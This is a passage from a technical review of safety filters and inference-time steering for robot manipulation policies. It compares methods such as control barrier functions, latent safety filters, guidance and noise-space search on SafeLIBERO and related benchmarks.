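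*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does include the filter in training, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The policy trains with the same filter it will have at deployment, so it learns from the effects of each correction and develops strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. No one has to guess which states the filter will produce, but the method requires a reward for the task and a great deal of practice, whereas Huang and colleagues needed only 150 more demonstrations.

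## Benchmarks where safety filters help as well as harm

Huang and colleagues used a safety filter from an earlier system, VLSA. With this filter, π0.5 completed only 2 of 40 episodes after training on ordinary demonstrations. In VLSA's own tests, the filter raised π0.5's success rate by about ten percentage points without any retraining. A filter can push a robot into unfamiliar states, but it can also prevent a collision that would have spoiled the episode. Which effect is larger varies between benchmarks, and even between tasks in the same benchmark.

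### SafeLIBERO and the VLSA filter

The arm rarely hits anything in the original Libero tasks, so Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SafeLIBERO in *VLSA*. It adds household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks, four from each of the suites Spatial, Goal, Object and Long. The obstacle stands near the target object on Level I and blocks the arm's path on Level II. Each task has 50 layouts per level, so a full test has 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end the episode, so a policy can hit the obstacle and still succeed.

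At the start of an episode, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a CBF program then keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper from overlapping one around that object. The program does not constrain the rest of the arm or account for any other objects.

The filter intervenes only when the gripper is close to the obstacle. In Hu and colleagues' model of the arm, a full command along one axis moves the gripper at 20 cm per second, and α is 10 per second. If the gripper heads straight for the obstacle at that speed, it exceeds the limit α·h only when the gap between the ellipsoids is less than 2 cm.

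With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and π0.5's success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without it, the arm often got stuck against an obstacle or knocked it over so that it hid the target. Success rose by 9 to 23 percentage points on three suites but fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on Long. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm to heights or into other states that rarely appear in the training data, where the policy behaves erratically and does not find its way back to the goal. They recommended training data that cover such states, and Huang and colleagues later collected such data.

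### What the filters gain and lose

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran VLSA alongside their own filter, VLPSA, which protects the whole arm and any object in the gripper. They gave VLSA the true identity of the obstacle, checked every contact in the simulator, adjusted the success criteria and ran all controllers at 100 commands a second, so their figures differ from the original ones. The table gives percentages in the order no filter / VLSA / VLPSA, from 400 episodes per suite.

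| Suite | Success | No collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.8 / 73.8 / 72.2 | 20.8 / 70.5 / 89.8 | 19.2 / 59.8 / 66.5 |
| Goal | 49.8 / 85.2 / 57.8 | 27.8 / 88.2 / 86.8 | 20.0 / 76.8 / 53.2 |
| Object | 49.5 / 68.2 / 39.0 | 26.8 / 73.5 / 94.2 | 20.8 / 55.0 / 38.2 |
| Long | 39.5 / 45.0 / 53.0 | 17.0 / 59.8 / 94.0 | 13.2 / 26.0 / 50.2 |
| Overall | 49.1 / 68.1 / 55.5 | 23.1 / 73.0 / 91.2 | 18.3 / 54.4 / 52.1 |

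The VLSA and VLPSA filters both raised overall success. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, and their safe success rates were nearly the same.

The overall figures allow a rough estimate of what a collision costs. Without a filter, 23.1% of episodes had no collision and 18.3% were also successful, so the policy succeeded in about 79% of its collision-free episodes. In the remaining episodes, it succeeded about 40% of the time. Suppose a filter prevented collisions and changed nothing else. If a share q of episodes then had no collision, the success rate would be

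0.79·q + 0.40·(1 − q).

For VLSA, with q = 0.730, this gives about 68.5%, almost exactly the 68.1% that Wilkinson and colleagues measured. For VLPSA, with q = 0.912, it gives about 76%, while the measured rate was 55.5%. By this estimate, VLPSA's alterations lowered the rate by about 20 points, and the collisions it prevented raised it by about 27.

The true harm may be smaller, because the episodes without collisions may have been easier from the start. VLSA also matches the estimate closely only on average. When the same calculation is done for each suite, VLSA is 17 points above the estimate on Goal and 14 points below it on Long.

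VLSA lowered success on Long from 54.3% to 46.3% in the first evaluation and raised it from 39.5% to 45.0% in the second. The filtered rates were nearly the same, so the effect reversed because the unfiltered baselines differed.

### Following the whole chunk

VLPSA computes its barrier function from a map of the occupied space around the robot. It sets h to zero on every obstacle surface and solves Poisson's equation,

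∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,

in the free space between them. Because f is negative, h comes out smooth and positive wherever there is room. The CBF condition must then hold at sample points spread over the arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points for that object too. Without these extra points, the share of episodes free of collisions fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

VLSA corrects each action separately, so with displacement actions any lag it causes lasts for the rest of the chunk. VLPSA instead joins the positions planned in the chunk into a continuous path, which the filter tracks at a higher rate than the policy plans. Let e be the difference between the planned and the actual pose of the gripper, and let V = ½·eᵀWe, where W is a matrix that weights the components of the error. The program looks for joint speeds that satisfy the safety condition strictly and also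 satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −γV + δ,

with a penalty on δ. In free space, this pulls the gripper back to the planned path, and the error shrinks roughly as e^(−γt/2). When an obstacle is in the way, δ increases and the gripper may lag behind or move aside until it can return.

Tracking thus makes displacement actions self-correcting, as position commands are, until the chunk ends. It does not fix a planned path that runs through an obstacle, and at the next observation the policy plans again from wherever the arm is. Wilkinson and colleagues did not compare tracking with action-by-action filtering in their system, so it is unknown how much tracking contributed to the results.

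### The failures on the Object suite

VLPSA lowered success on the Object suite from 49.5% to 39.0%, although safe success rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues describe failures in which the filter pushes the arm off its path and the policy then tries to pick up an object the filter will not let it touch. They regard this as a failure of the policy's vision and language, since the robot reaches for the wrong object. In other failures, the robot already holds an object and needs a detour planned well ahead, but each movement the policy proposes is unsafe.

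A policy that pursues a forbidden object can keep trying until time runs out. VLPSA failed without any collision in 56% of episodes on this suite, compared with 18.5% for VLSA. Success was just as low (38.0%) when VLPSA did not protect the held object, so that protection was not the cause. VLSA may have done better because it guards only one obstacle, so a misdirected policy can bump into anything else and continue.

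Protecting the whole arm does not have to lower performance this much. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also protects the arm and the held object on SafeLIBERO, but it corrects each gripper command individually and does not track the chunk. It reports a safe success rate of 59.38%, with no collision in 97.38% of episodes. It uses its own definition of collision, so its success rate is only roughly comparable with VLPSA's 52.1%.

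### When a collision costs the task

A filter also has to distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is supposed to touch. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the policy itself to identify that object. Attention heads are small components of a model that weigh parts of its input, and they found one in π0.5 that concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach. At every step, their filter exempts this object and treats all others as obstacles. For comparison, they built a simple version of VLSA that places one ellipsoid at the obstacle's true position and never updates it.

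Averaged over the two levels with static obstacles, the attention-guided filter raised success from 58% to 75% on Spatial, from 56% to 75% on Object and from 59% to 85% on Goal. On Long it lowered success from 53% to 42%, while the fixed ellipsoid left it at 54%. The attention signal may explain this drop. In 80 Long episodes under the fixed filter, early attention to the right object predicted success very well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.93). When the policy attends to the wrong object, the attention-guided filter exempts that object and blocks the way to the real target.

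Park and colleagues also added a Level III, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. The average safe success rate was 56% with their filter and 26% with the fixed ellipsoid, which no longer matched the obstacle's position.

On the Spatial suite, the attention-guided filter raised success from 49.0% to 87.5% on Level II but lowered it from 86.5% to 66.5% on Level III. Without a filter, the policy collided about equally often on both levels, in 88.0% of Level II episodes and 84.5% of Level III episodes. But collisions did little harm to task success on Level III, where the policy still completed the task in 85% of the episodes with collisions, compared with 43% on Level II.

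*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests learned filters that take a written safety rule as input, and its results include the two extremes. In one task, a controller placed a block in its goal region in all 50 scenes, although it hit a forbidden object in 76% of them. Preventing collisions could not raise the success rate, because it was already 100%. The filters lowered the collision rate to 46–56% and the success rate to 40–62%.

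In another task, the rule specified the order in which to stack three blocks. The controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers made sure that this was the wrong one. It never succeeded without a filter, and with the filters it succeeded in 28% to 52% of episodes. Tabbara and colleagues designed these controllers for the individual tasks, so the losses in the first task may be unrelated to demonstrations or unfamiliar states.

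Many ordinary benchmarks resemble the first task more than the second. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores existing policies on whether they disturb other objects, hit fixtures or handle objects unsafely. On its household tasks, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded in 43.1% of episodes, was safe in 52.0%, and both succeeded and was unsafe in 20.0%. It therefore succeeded in about 44% of its safe episodes and 42% of its unsafe ones. A filter could make such a policy much safer, but preventing violations would hardly raise its success rate.

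### Choosing among the policy's own actions

A filter can also take its replacement from the policy, because some of the chunks that a generative policy samples for one observation may be safe when others are not. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tests this with the best possible prediction, an exact copy of the simulator:

1. The policy proposes a chunk of ten actions, and the filter runs it in the copy.
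2. If the chunk breaks no safety rule there, the robot executes its first five actions, and the policy plans again.
3. Otherwise the filter runs 15 other chunks sampled from the policy and chooses the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also tries lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, either straight up or slightly away from the nearest object, and uses this movement if it breaks fewer rules.

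The rules come mostly from *SafeVLA-Bench*. An episode is unsafe if, for example, an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 mm or a contact force exceeds 200 newtons.

The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 points. Success rates changed by at most three points, except for π0.5 on Libero-10, where success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Without the filter, π0.5 had completed 88% of both its safe and its unsafe episodes on Libero-10, so preventing violations could not be expected to raise its success rate. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful still rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

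The losses were small partly because the filter rarely acted. In Bolla's tests, it replaced π0.5's chunk at 4.9% of decisions on Libero-10 and 3.6% on Libero-Spatial. The replacement was often another chunk that the policy might have produced, which should keep the robot close to the demonstrations. On Libero-10, 48 of the 50 episodes that the filter made safe included at least one such replacement.

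Bolla also tested the lifting movements without the other candidates. They improved safety nearly as much, but lowered success on Libero-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 when the other candidates were included. Choosing among the policy's own chunks may therefore help preserve success, but the difference is small. Resampling alone is not enough, because at more than 40% of the decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 samples was safe.

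No robot could use this filter in its current form. When the first chunk is unsafe, the simulations take five to eight seconds, but the robot executes a chunk's five actions in a quarter of a second. The filter also needs object positions far more precise than cameras usually give. On Libero-Spatial, a typical position error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the gain in safety. Learned models ranked the candidate chunks little better than chance.

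### Filters that learn from recorded failures

Some dangers, such as toppling a stack by pulling out a block, are hard to express as a distance. A latent safety filter learns them from recordings. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how an action will change z. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative for failure states. Reinforcement learning uses these two networks to produce a value V(z), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It also produces a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. If the policy's action would lead to a state where V is near zero or below, the robot executes the fallback policy's action instead, whereas a CBF program would look for the safe action closest to the policy's.

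The world model's predictions can be wrong in states that are rare in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives into a region missing from the recordings. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger.

Their version, UNISafe, counts such predictions as failures. Several extra networks predict the next latent state, and the filter computes a number u from their disagreement. The networks tend to agree on transitions like those in the recordings and to disagree on others. UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) with

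min{ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. Suppose ℓ is 0.8, so the state looks safe, but u exceeds ε by 0.3. With κ = 1, the result is −0.3, and the filter treats the state as a failure. It then learns to avoid not only such states but also those from which it could not avoid them. Seo and colleagues set ε using recordings held back from training, so that familiar transitions seldom exceed it.

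Both filters were tested on a simulated arm that has to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results in percent for a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe runs. The hard setting varies the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Setting and filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time | Steps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
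| Normal, no filter | 52 | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| Normal, known failures only | 42 | 51 | 7 | 9.3 |
| Normal, UNISafe | 57 | 15 | 28 | 37.6 |
| Hard, no filter | 17 | 58 | 25 | 0 |
| Hard, known failures only | 18 | 62 | 20 | 6.4 |
| Hard, UNISafe | 38 | 31 | 31 | 21.9 |

In the normal setting, the filter designed to avoid only recorded failures made the robot both less safe and less successful. According to Seo and colleagues, this kind of filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions and so proposes unsafe ones. But the same filter raised safe success from 58% to 68% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, whose runs had supplied the world model's training data. Without a filter, the world model's average error was 59.3 with that policy and 89.8 with the diffusion policy. The diffusion policy apparently took the robot into situations less like the world model's training data, so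 at least part of the harm came from gaps in the filter's training rather than the policy's.

UNISafe reduced failures in the normal setting by 29 points, but safe success rose by only 5 points because most of the episodes that would have failed ran out of time instead. UNISafe also keeps the robot in states familiar to the world model, but those states may be unfamiliar to the diffusion policy. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, including failures, so it could recognise states that were not in any of the policy's 200 demonstrations.

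### How often and how far

The number of altered actions poorly predicts how much a filter harms performance. UNISafe altered four times as many steps as the simpler latent filter but had a higher safe success rate. When a filter rarely alters actions, as with Bolla's filter, the policy controls the robot for most of the task, but one bad replacement action can still topple a stack.

Where an alteration leaves the robot probably matters more. Switching to another of the policy's own action chunks keeps the robot near the demonstrations, and a 2 cm lift moves it only slightly. The unusual heights that Hu and colleagues saw are further from the demonstrations, and on the Object suite VLPSA's corrections were enough to make the policy reach for the wrong object.

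Distance may also explain why a filter of VLSA's design improved π0.5's performance on SafeLIBERO but ruined it in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the obstacles may have required a wider detour. Blocking the direct path does not explain the difference by itself, because SafeLIBERO's Level II obstacles also block it, and the fixed-ellipsoid filter still raised success on Spatial at that level from 49.0% to 80.5%. Huang and colleagues' policy had also learned each task from demonstrations that took the direct path, whereas the π0.5 tested on SafeLIBERO had trained on Libero, whose many tasks and layouts may have taught it to act from a wider range of arm positions.

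## Altering actions while they are being generated

Inference-time steering changes an action chunk while the policy is still generating it, whereas safety filters correct the chunk after it is finished. The strength of the steering largely determines how well the remaining denoising steps can accommodate the change.

### A pull at every denoising step

The most common method is guidance. The programmer writes a cost ξ(a) that is low for the chunks a user wants, such as the distance between the planned path and a path the user has sketched. At each denoising step, the program adds the gradient of this cost to the network's noise estimate ε:

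ε̂ = ε(a, o) + β·∇ξ(a).

The program then subtracts part of ε̂ from the half-finished action chunk. The ε term moves the chunk towards demonstrated movements, the gradient moves it towards a lower cost, and β sets the balance between them. With flow matching, the program instead adds the negative gradient of the cost to the network's output.

Suppose the demonstrators passed an obstacle either 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right of its centre, with a spread of about 1 cm. The user's cost pulls the path towards the centre line, perhaps because the goal lies directly behind the obstacle. Let a be the path's distance from that line in centimetres. Near the right-hand route, the denoising pull is proportional to a − 10 and the user's pull to w·a, where w is the relative strength of the guidance. The two balance where

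(a − 10) + w·a = 0, so a = 10/(1 + w).

With w = 0.1, the path runs 9.1 cm from the centre line, which is within the demonstrated spread. With w = 1, it runs 5 cm from the centre line, where nobody demonstrated a path. A gripper that needs 6 cm of clearance would then hit the obstacle.

Guidance is much safer when it only selects between the demonstrated routes. While the chunk is still mostly noise, a slight pull to the right is enough to select the right-hand route, and the later denoising steps can then bring the path to 10 cm without further guidance.

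Strong guidance also makes the network's noise estimates less accurate. The network learned to estimate noise in demonstrated chunks, and a partly denoised chunk that guidance has altered looks different from those it was trained on. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) explains that the resulting errors compound as denoising continues, which happens before the robot executes any of the chunk.

Du and Song compute the cost using a separate network that predicts, from the current camera image and the half-finished chunk, what the scene will look like later. The cost is low if the prediction resembles example images of the outcome the user wants, and high if it resembles outcomes to avoid. In simulated tasks with objects such as drawers and switches, the robot showed the requested behaviour in 70% of runs on average, 8.7 times as often as without steering. The unsteered policy received no request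 and spread its attempts over everything it had learned, so the result mainly shows that guidance can select among behaviours the policy has already learned.

### Following the user or the demonstrations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, gave an early account of what happens when the user's wishes and the demonstrations conflict. Their users could click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path or push the arm by hand. The study compared six ways of sampling:

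- **Random sampling** ignores the user and serves as the baseline.
- **Ranking** draws a batch of chunks and executes the one closest to the user's input.
- **Output perturbation** overwrites the beginning of the movement with the user's own and lets the policy continue from there.
- **Biased initialisation** starts the denoising from a noisy copy of the user's input instead of pure noise.
- **Guided diffusion** adds the gradient at each denoising step.
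- **Stochastic sampling** also adds the gradient, but repeats the update several times at each noise level before moving on to the next.

In a simulated maze, a diffusion policy was steered with sketches that sometimes ran through walls. Guided diffusion reduced the average distance between path and sketch from 0.28 to 0.18 but raised the collision rate from 1% to 6%. Stochastic sampling reduced the distance to 0.12 and left the collision rate at 1%. Output perturbation raised the diffusion policy's collision rate from 1% to 2%, but it raised the rate for ACT, the other chunk-predicting policy, from 16% to 35%.

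The next table gives percentages for a simulated block-stacking task and a real toy kitchen. "Followed" means the robot did what the user intended, whether or not the movement succeeded.

| Task and method | Followed | Succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, ranking | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Blocks, guidance throughout | 86 | 15 | 15 |
| Blocks, guidance in the early steps only | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| Kitchen, no steering | 38 | 90 | 34 |
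| Kitchen, guidance | 37 | 82 | 32 |
| Kitchen, stochastic sampling | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Kitchen, pushing the arm | 89 | 37 | 30 |

In block stacking, switching the guidance off partway through lowered obedience by 3 points and raised the success rate by 69 points. The robot's path curved like the user's sketch when guidance continued throughout, but with early guidance only, the robot went to the right block along a straight line, as in its training data. Early guidance was enough because the user only needed to choose a block, and the later guidance just bent the path.

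In the kitchen test, pushing the arm was the most reliable way to change what the robot was doing, but also the most likely to make it fail at the task. Of the attempts that followed the user, 34% succeeded after a push, 77% with stochastic sampling and 89% when the policy happened to choose the intended movement unaided. Like a safety filter, a push leaves the arm in a position the policy did not choose, and the policy has to continue from there. Guidance did not help in this test because Wang and colleagues had to keep it weak, as higher strengths produced incoherent movements.

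They attribute the advantage of stochastic sampling to the distribution it approximates. Guided diffusion samples from roughly the sum of the policy's and the user's distributions, so it can return an action chunk that is likely only under the user's distribution. Stochastic sampling comes closer to sampling from their product, which is high only where both are high. In *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues derive a guidance term that in theory allows exact sampling from the target distribution.

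Even exact sampling would not remove the trade-off. In the obstacle example, the product of the two distributions also peaks at 10/(1 + w) on the right-hand side, so at w = 1 a perfect sampler would still send the gripper into the obstacle. The product keeps the path close to the demonstrated route only where the policy's probability falls off steeply. If the demonstrators had kept to within 1 mm of their route instead of 1 cm, the same pull would have moved the path by only about 1 mm.

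Other systems let the user directly set the balance between their input and the policy. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns a person's rough input into a draft action, which the policy refines by denoising. A tunable starting step for the denoising determines how much of the draft remains.

### Steering a policy that was already right

Steering can also lower success when the user's target is correct. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) steers frozen VLAs by adding learned offsets to the network's internal representation of the action at every denoising step. Each offset moves the gripper in a consistent direction. At deployment, the program adjusts the offsets' strengths until the movement is predicted to end near a target position, with a penalty on large strengths.

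The targets came from the simulator, so their positions were accurate. The table gives success rates in percent on 62 hard Libero tasks and on four altered versions of the ordinary Libero suites.

| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 steered | π0 | π0 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 5.3 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Objects in new positions | 26.6 | 45.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |
| New goals | 26.0 | 52.1 | 21.1 | 34.2 |
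| Objects with a new appearance | 86.5 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 64.2 |
| Instructions in new words | 96.4 | 84.1 | 88.1 | 71.6 |

Steering helped where the policy usually reached for the wrong object, but did harm where it usually reached for the right one. With reworded instructions, steering must have caused failures in at least one in eight of the episodes that π0.5 would otherwise have completed. The offsets control only the gripper's position, while the policy still controls grasping and release. Pushing the gripper towards the object's position may therefore disrupt an approach that would have ended in a good grasp.

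A simpler version applied only the single offset that best matched the required direction. It lowered π0's success rate with reworded instructions from 88.1% to 38.6%, but π0.5's only from 96.4% to 79.9%. The two policies differed by only 8.3 points without steering, so a policy's success rate without steering is a poor guide to how much steering will lower it.

Gökmen and colleagues also tried an alteration outside the sampler, in which a position controller moved the gripper straight towards the target and returned control to the policy 8 cm away. On the hard tasks, this raised π0.5's success from 5.3% to 16.7%, nearly as much as steering did. Across the four altered versions, however, the controller lowered average success from 58.9% to 36.6%, while steering raised it to 63.8%. They attribute the loss to the straight path, which makes no use of what the policy has learned about approaching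 objects and avoiding obstacles. The policy may also have had to take over in an unfamiliar pose, but the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

One way to limit the harm is to steer only when the policy seems to be failing. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models to suggest corrections when the policy's successive predictions for the same moments disagree, then blends the suggestions into the denoising through guidance. This raised π0's average success over seven simulated tasks from 67.1% to 72.2%. In 11 further tasks with other policies and robots, success fell in only two, by less than a percentage point each, which could be chance.

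On one task, the benefit peaked at a single guidance strength and dropped sharply on either side of it. Executing the suggested correction instead of the policy's action drastically reduced success. Ali and colleagues think this is partly because the suggestions came from a short list of crude movements, so their result does not show that every override would do so badly.

Some alterations lower success because they conflict with the task, not because the actions are unfamiliar. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) changes how fast or how high a VLA moves the gripper by altering its internal representations. Applying the full change sometimes caused a sharp drop in success, so the method blends the altered representation with the original. Changing the speed this way largely preserved success, but changing the vertical movement did not. When the task was to put an object in a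 basket, for example, reducing the vertical movement kept the gripper too low to lift the object over the edge, and no sampler could both keep it that low and complete the task.

### Barrier conditions inside the sampler

Guidance makes unsafe chunks less likely but does not exclude them. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) replaces the pull with a hard condition. It applies to planners, in which a diffusion model generates a whole path as a series of waypoints. During denoising, each waypoint moves a little at every step, and the program treats this movement as if the waypoint were a small robot. If x is the waypoint's position and u the change that the sampler proposes, the program picks the nearest change that satisfies a barrier condition such as

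∇h(x)·u ≥ −α·h(x).

This is the safety filter's CBF condition, applied over denoising steps instead of time. It prevents a waypoint in free space from entering an obstacle and forces one that starts inside an obstacle to move outwards.

However, waypoints can get stuck. For example, the random starting noise may put a waypoint in front of an obstacle when its place in the finished path is directly behind that obstacle. Denoising then moves the waypoint straight at the obstacle, and it stalls at the boundary, as a filtered robot does when it approaches an obstacle head-on. Neighbouring waypoints may have ended up on the far side, leaving a gap in the path that the robot cannot follow as planned.

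Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, argue that most of these interventions are unnecessary, because the robot never executes the half-finished paths. Their planner works in two phases:

1. It generates a complete path by flow matching, usually in a single step and with no safety condition.
2. It refines this path in many small steps. A factor of 1 − t makes the network's influence fade as t goes from 0 to 1, and the barrier condition pushes any unsafe waypoints out of the obstacles.

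By the second phase, most waypoints are already close to their final places, so the unsafe ones need only a short push.

The push also has to finish in time. Under the ordinary condition, the depth of a violation shrinks as e^(−αt) and never quite reaches zero. Yang and colleagues replace α·h with a term proportional to |h|^ρ, where ρ is less than 1 (h now includes a small safety margin). A waypoint whose violation has depth d then reaches safety within

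d^(1−ρ) / (ε·(1 − ρ)),

where ε is a constant that the programmer chooses. With d = 0.25, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 2, this takes half of the second phase. The program may relax the condition at the beginning of the phase to keep waypoints from getting stuck, and the clock starts when the relaxation ends.

The table shows the results of 100 runs per method in a maze with two obstacles. A negative barrier value means that at least one waypoint was inside an obstacle. A run counts as trapped if two neighbouring waypoints are further apart than a set threshold.

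| Planner | Lowest barrier value | Trapped runs (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no constraint | −0.825 | 0 | 1.572 |
| Diffusion, barrier throughout, robust version | 0.010 | 100 | 1.435 |
| Diffusion, barrier throughout, relaxed version | 0.010 | 72 | 1.442 |
| Diffusion, barrier throughout, time-varying version | −0.003 | 69 | 1.506 |
| Flow matching, barrier throughout, relaxed version | 0.010 | 12 | 1.401 |
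| Flow matching, path first and barrier afterwards | 0.010 | 0 | 1.632 |

The three diffusion planners with barriers are versions of *SafeDiffuser* that Yang and colleagues ran using a broader definition of a trap than the original. Part of the improvement comes from flow matching, which reduced trapped runs from 72% to 12% with the relaxed version, even when the barrier applied throughout generation. Generating the path before applying the barrier eliminated the remaining trapped runs without lowering the score, which was 1.632 with or without the safety condition.

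Traps do not always lower the task score. With a different diffusion sampler, the robust version had traps in every run and still scored 1.575, slightly above the 1.565 of the same sampler without constraints. The two-phase method also had only a small advantage in block stacking, the study's one manipulation task, where it scored 0.76 and *SafeDiffuser* scored 0.72, with standard deviations of about 0.05. Its speed advantage was clearer. With four refinement steps, it produced a safe maze path in 23 milliseconds, while the older method took 1.2 seconds.

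Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) observe in *D-SafeMPC* that when a diffusion model generates a poor path, an optimiser correcting it afterwards may never find a safe and feasible one. Their method therefore uses a model predictive controller to refine the path at every denoising step, optimising it against the robot's physical limits. In simulations with a Franka arm and static or moving obstacles, this improved both safety and task success over earlier methods. The best time to intervene may depend on how good the unconstrained plan is.

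### Choosing the noise

A program can also steer a policy by choosing the starting noise, without changing the denoising. Flow-matching samplers, and diffusion samplers that add no fresh noise during denoising, are deterministic, so for a given observation the starting noise determines the action chunk.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, train a small second network to choose the starting noise based on the observed state. The frozen policy turns that noise into a chunk of actions, and reinforcement learning trains the second network to choose noise that leads to success. This training treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so it needs no access to the policy's weights. In some real-world tests, success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes of practice.

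Practice of this kind requires a reward and a robot that can afford to fail. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, search for suitable noise during the task instead. Their method, INSPO, uses policies that turn noise x into a chunk with a single network evaluation, so the program can cheaply compute how a change in the noise would change the movement. It works as follows:

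1. The program draws 8 to 32 noise vectors and computes the chunk that each one gives.
2. It predicts the robot's movement for each chunk and penalises collisions and other violations.
3. It adjusts the noise vectors by gradient descent until at least one gives a safe movement, or until it reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. Among the safe candidates, it picks the one whose noise has changed least.

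A further penalty keeps the noise ordinary. A random Gaussian vector with D entries has a squared length close to D, so the program adds

(‖x‖²/D − 1)²

to the cost. Chen and colleagues argue that the policy still generates every action, so the actions stay within what it has learned. They compared INSPO with guidance and with action projection, which edits the finished chunk until it meets the constraints.

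Each row of the table gives percentages from 50 episodes. The robot had to avoid a moving obstacle and, in the can task, also keep the can upright. An episode with a violation never counts as a success, so the last column gives the percentage of episodes that had no violation but still failed.

| Test and method | Success | Violation | Safe but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Spatial, guidance of strength 1 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
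| Libero-Spatial, guidance of strength 10 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| Libero-Spatial, guidance of strength 100 | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Libero-Spatial, projection | 60 | 14 | 26 |
| Libero-Spatial, INSPO | 86 | 2 | 12 |
| Can, robot state as input, projection | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Can, robot state as input, INSPO | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Can, images as input, projection | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Can, images as input, INSPO | 88 | 2 | 10 |

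Unsteered policies succeeded in at least 98% of episodes without added constraints and at most 8% of episodes with them. On Libero-Spatial, increasing the guidance from 1 to 10 prevented many collisions, but other failures replaced them, so the success rate did not improve. INSPO did much better there. In one run with action projection, the edited action avoided the obstacle but drove the robot into an out-of-distribution state, where it stayed until time ran out.

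In the can task, INSPO had fewer violations than projection, but 10 of its 100 episodes were safe and still failed, compared with one for projection. Generating every action through the policy evidently did not guarantee that the actions would complete the task. Editing the finished action was more harmful in pushing a T-shaped block around obstacles, where the exact contact matters. With the robot's state as input, projection scored 46.6 and INSPO scored 69.3, compared with 81.0 for the unsteered policy with no obstacles.

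The search also takes time. On Libero-Spatial, INSPO took an average of 0.43 seconds per decision (standard deviation 0.64), compared with 0.12 seconds for its policy alone. If a robot keeps moving during the search, the added delay would itself alter the robot's actions.

### Ordinary noise and unusual actions

Choosing the noise keeps actions close to the demonstrations only if the chosen values are typical of the Gaussian noise used in training. The policy learned to turn that noise into demonstrated actions, and Wagenmaker and colleagues state that noise from any other distribution may not produce actions that match the demonstrators'. In the obstacle example, a sampler that has learned the two routes perfectly turns a noise value of 1 into a path about 10 cm from the centre line. A value of 5, which almost never occurs at random, gives a path nearly 15 cm away.

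INSPO's penalty excludes some but not all unusual noise, because it depends only on the length of the whole vector. For example, a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has a squared length of exactly 100, so its penalty is zero, although an entry of 10 would practically never occur in Gaussian noise. Step 4 of the method makes such extremes less likely by favoring small changes.

Even ordinary noise can produce an action that nobody demonstrated. In the same example, negative noise leads to the left-hand route and positive noise to the right-hand one. Noise of exactly zero leads straight into the obstacle, because the pulls toward the two routes cancel at every step. Zero is the most likely value of Gaussian noise, so no test of the noise alone would flag it. With a perfect sampler, only about three random draws in ten million would end within 5 cm of the centre line. But a program that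 searches for noise with a low cost may find this narrow range of values if the cost favours the centre line. A real network's output changes more gradually from one route to the other, which probably makes the range wider.

A policy that is confident in one movement has the opposite problem, because its noise has little effect on the action. Gökmen and colleagues found that changing π0.5's starting noise by one unit moved the action by only about a thousandth of a unit per dimension. In one scene, the policy picked up the wrong object with all 32 noise samples, but their offsets led it to the right one in 26 of 32 attempts. On the hard Libero tasks, 100 steps of noise search raised success from 4.6% to 15.6% and took 9.8 seconds per decision. Two steps of adjusting the offsets raised success to 19.9% and took half a second per decision.

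They also note that any action reachable by steering during denoising could also be reached by searching over the noise, so an action is equally unfamiliar whichever method produced it. Their own method needs a separate penalty on offsets that produce movements unlike those in the demonstrations. In the version that needs less computation, this penalty reduced the roughness of the predicted paths from 14 times to 5.8 times that of the unsteered policy's paths.

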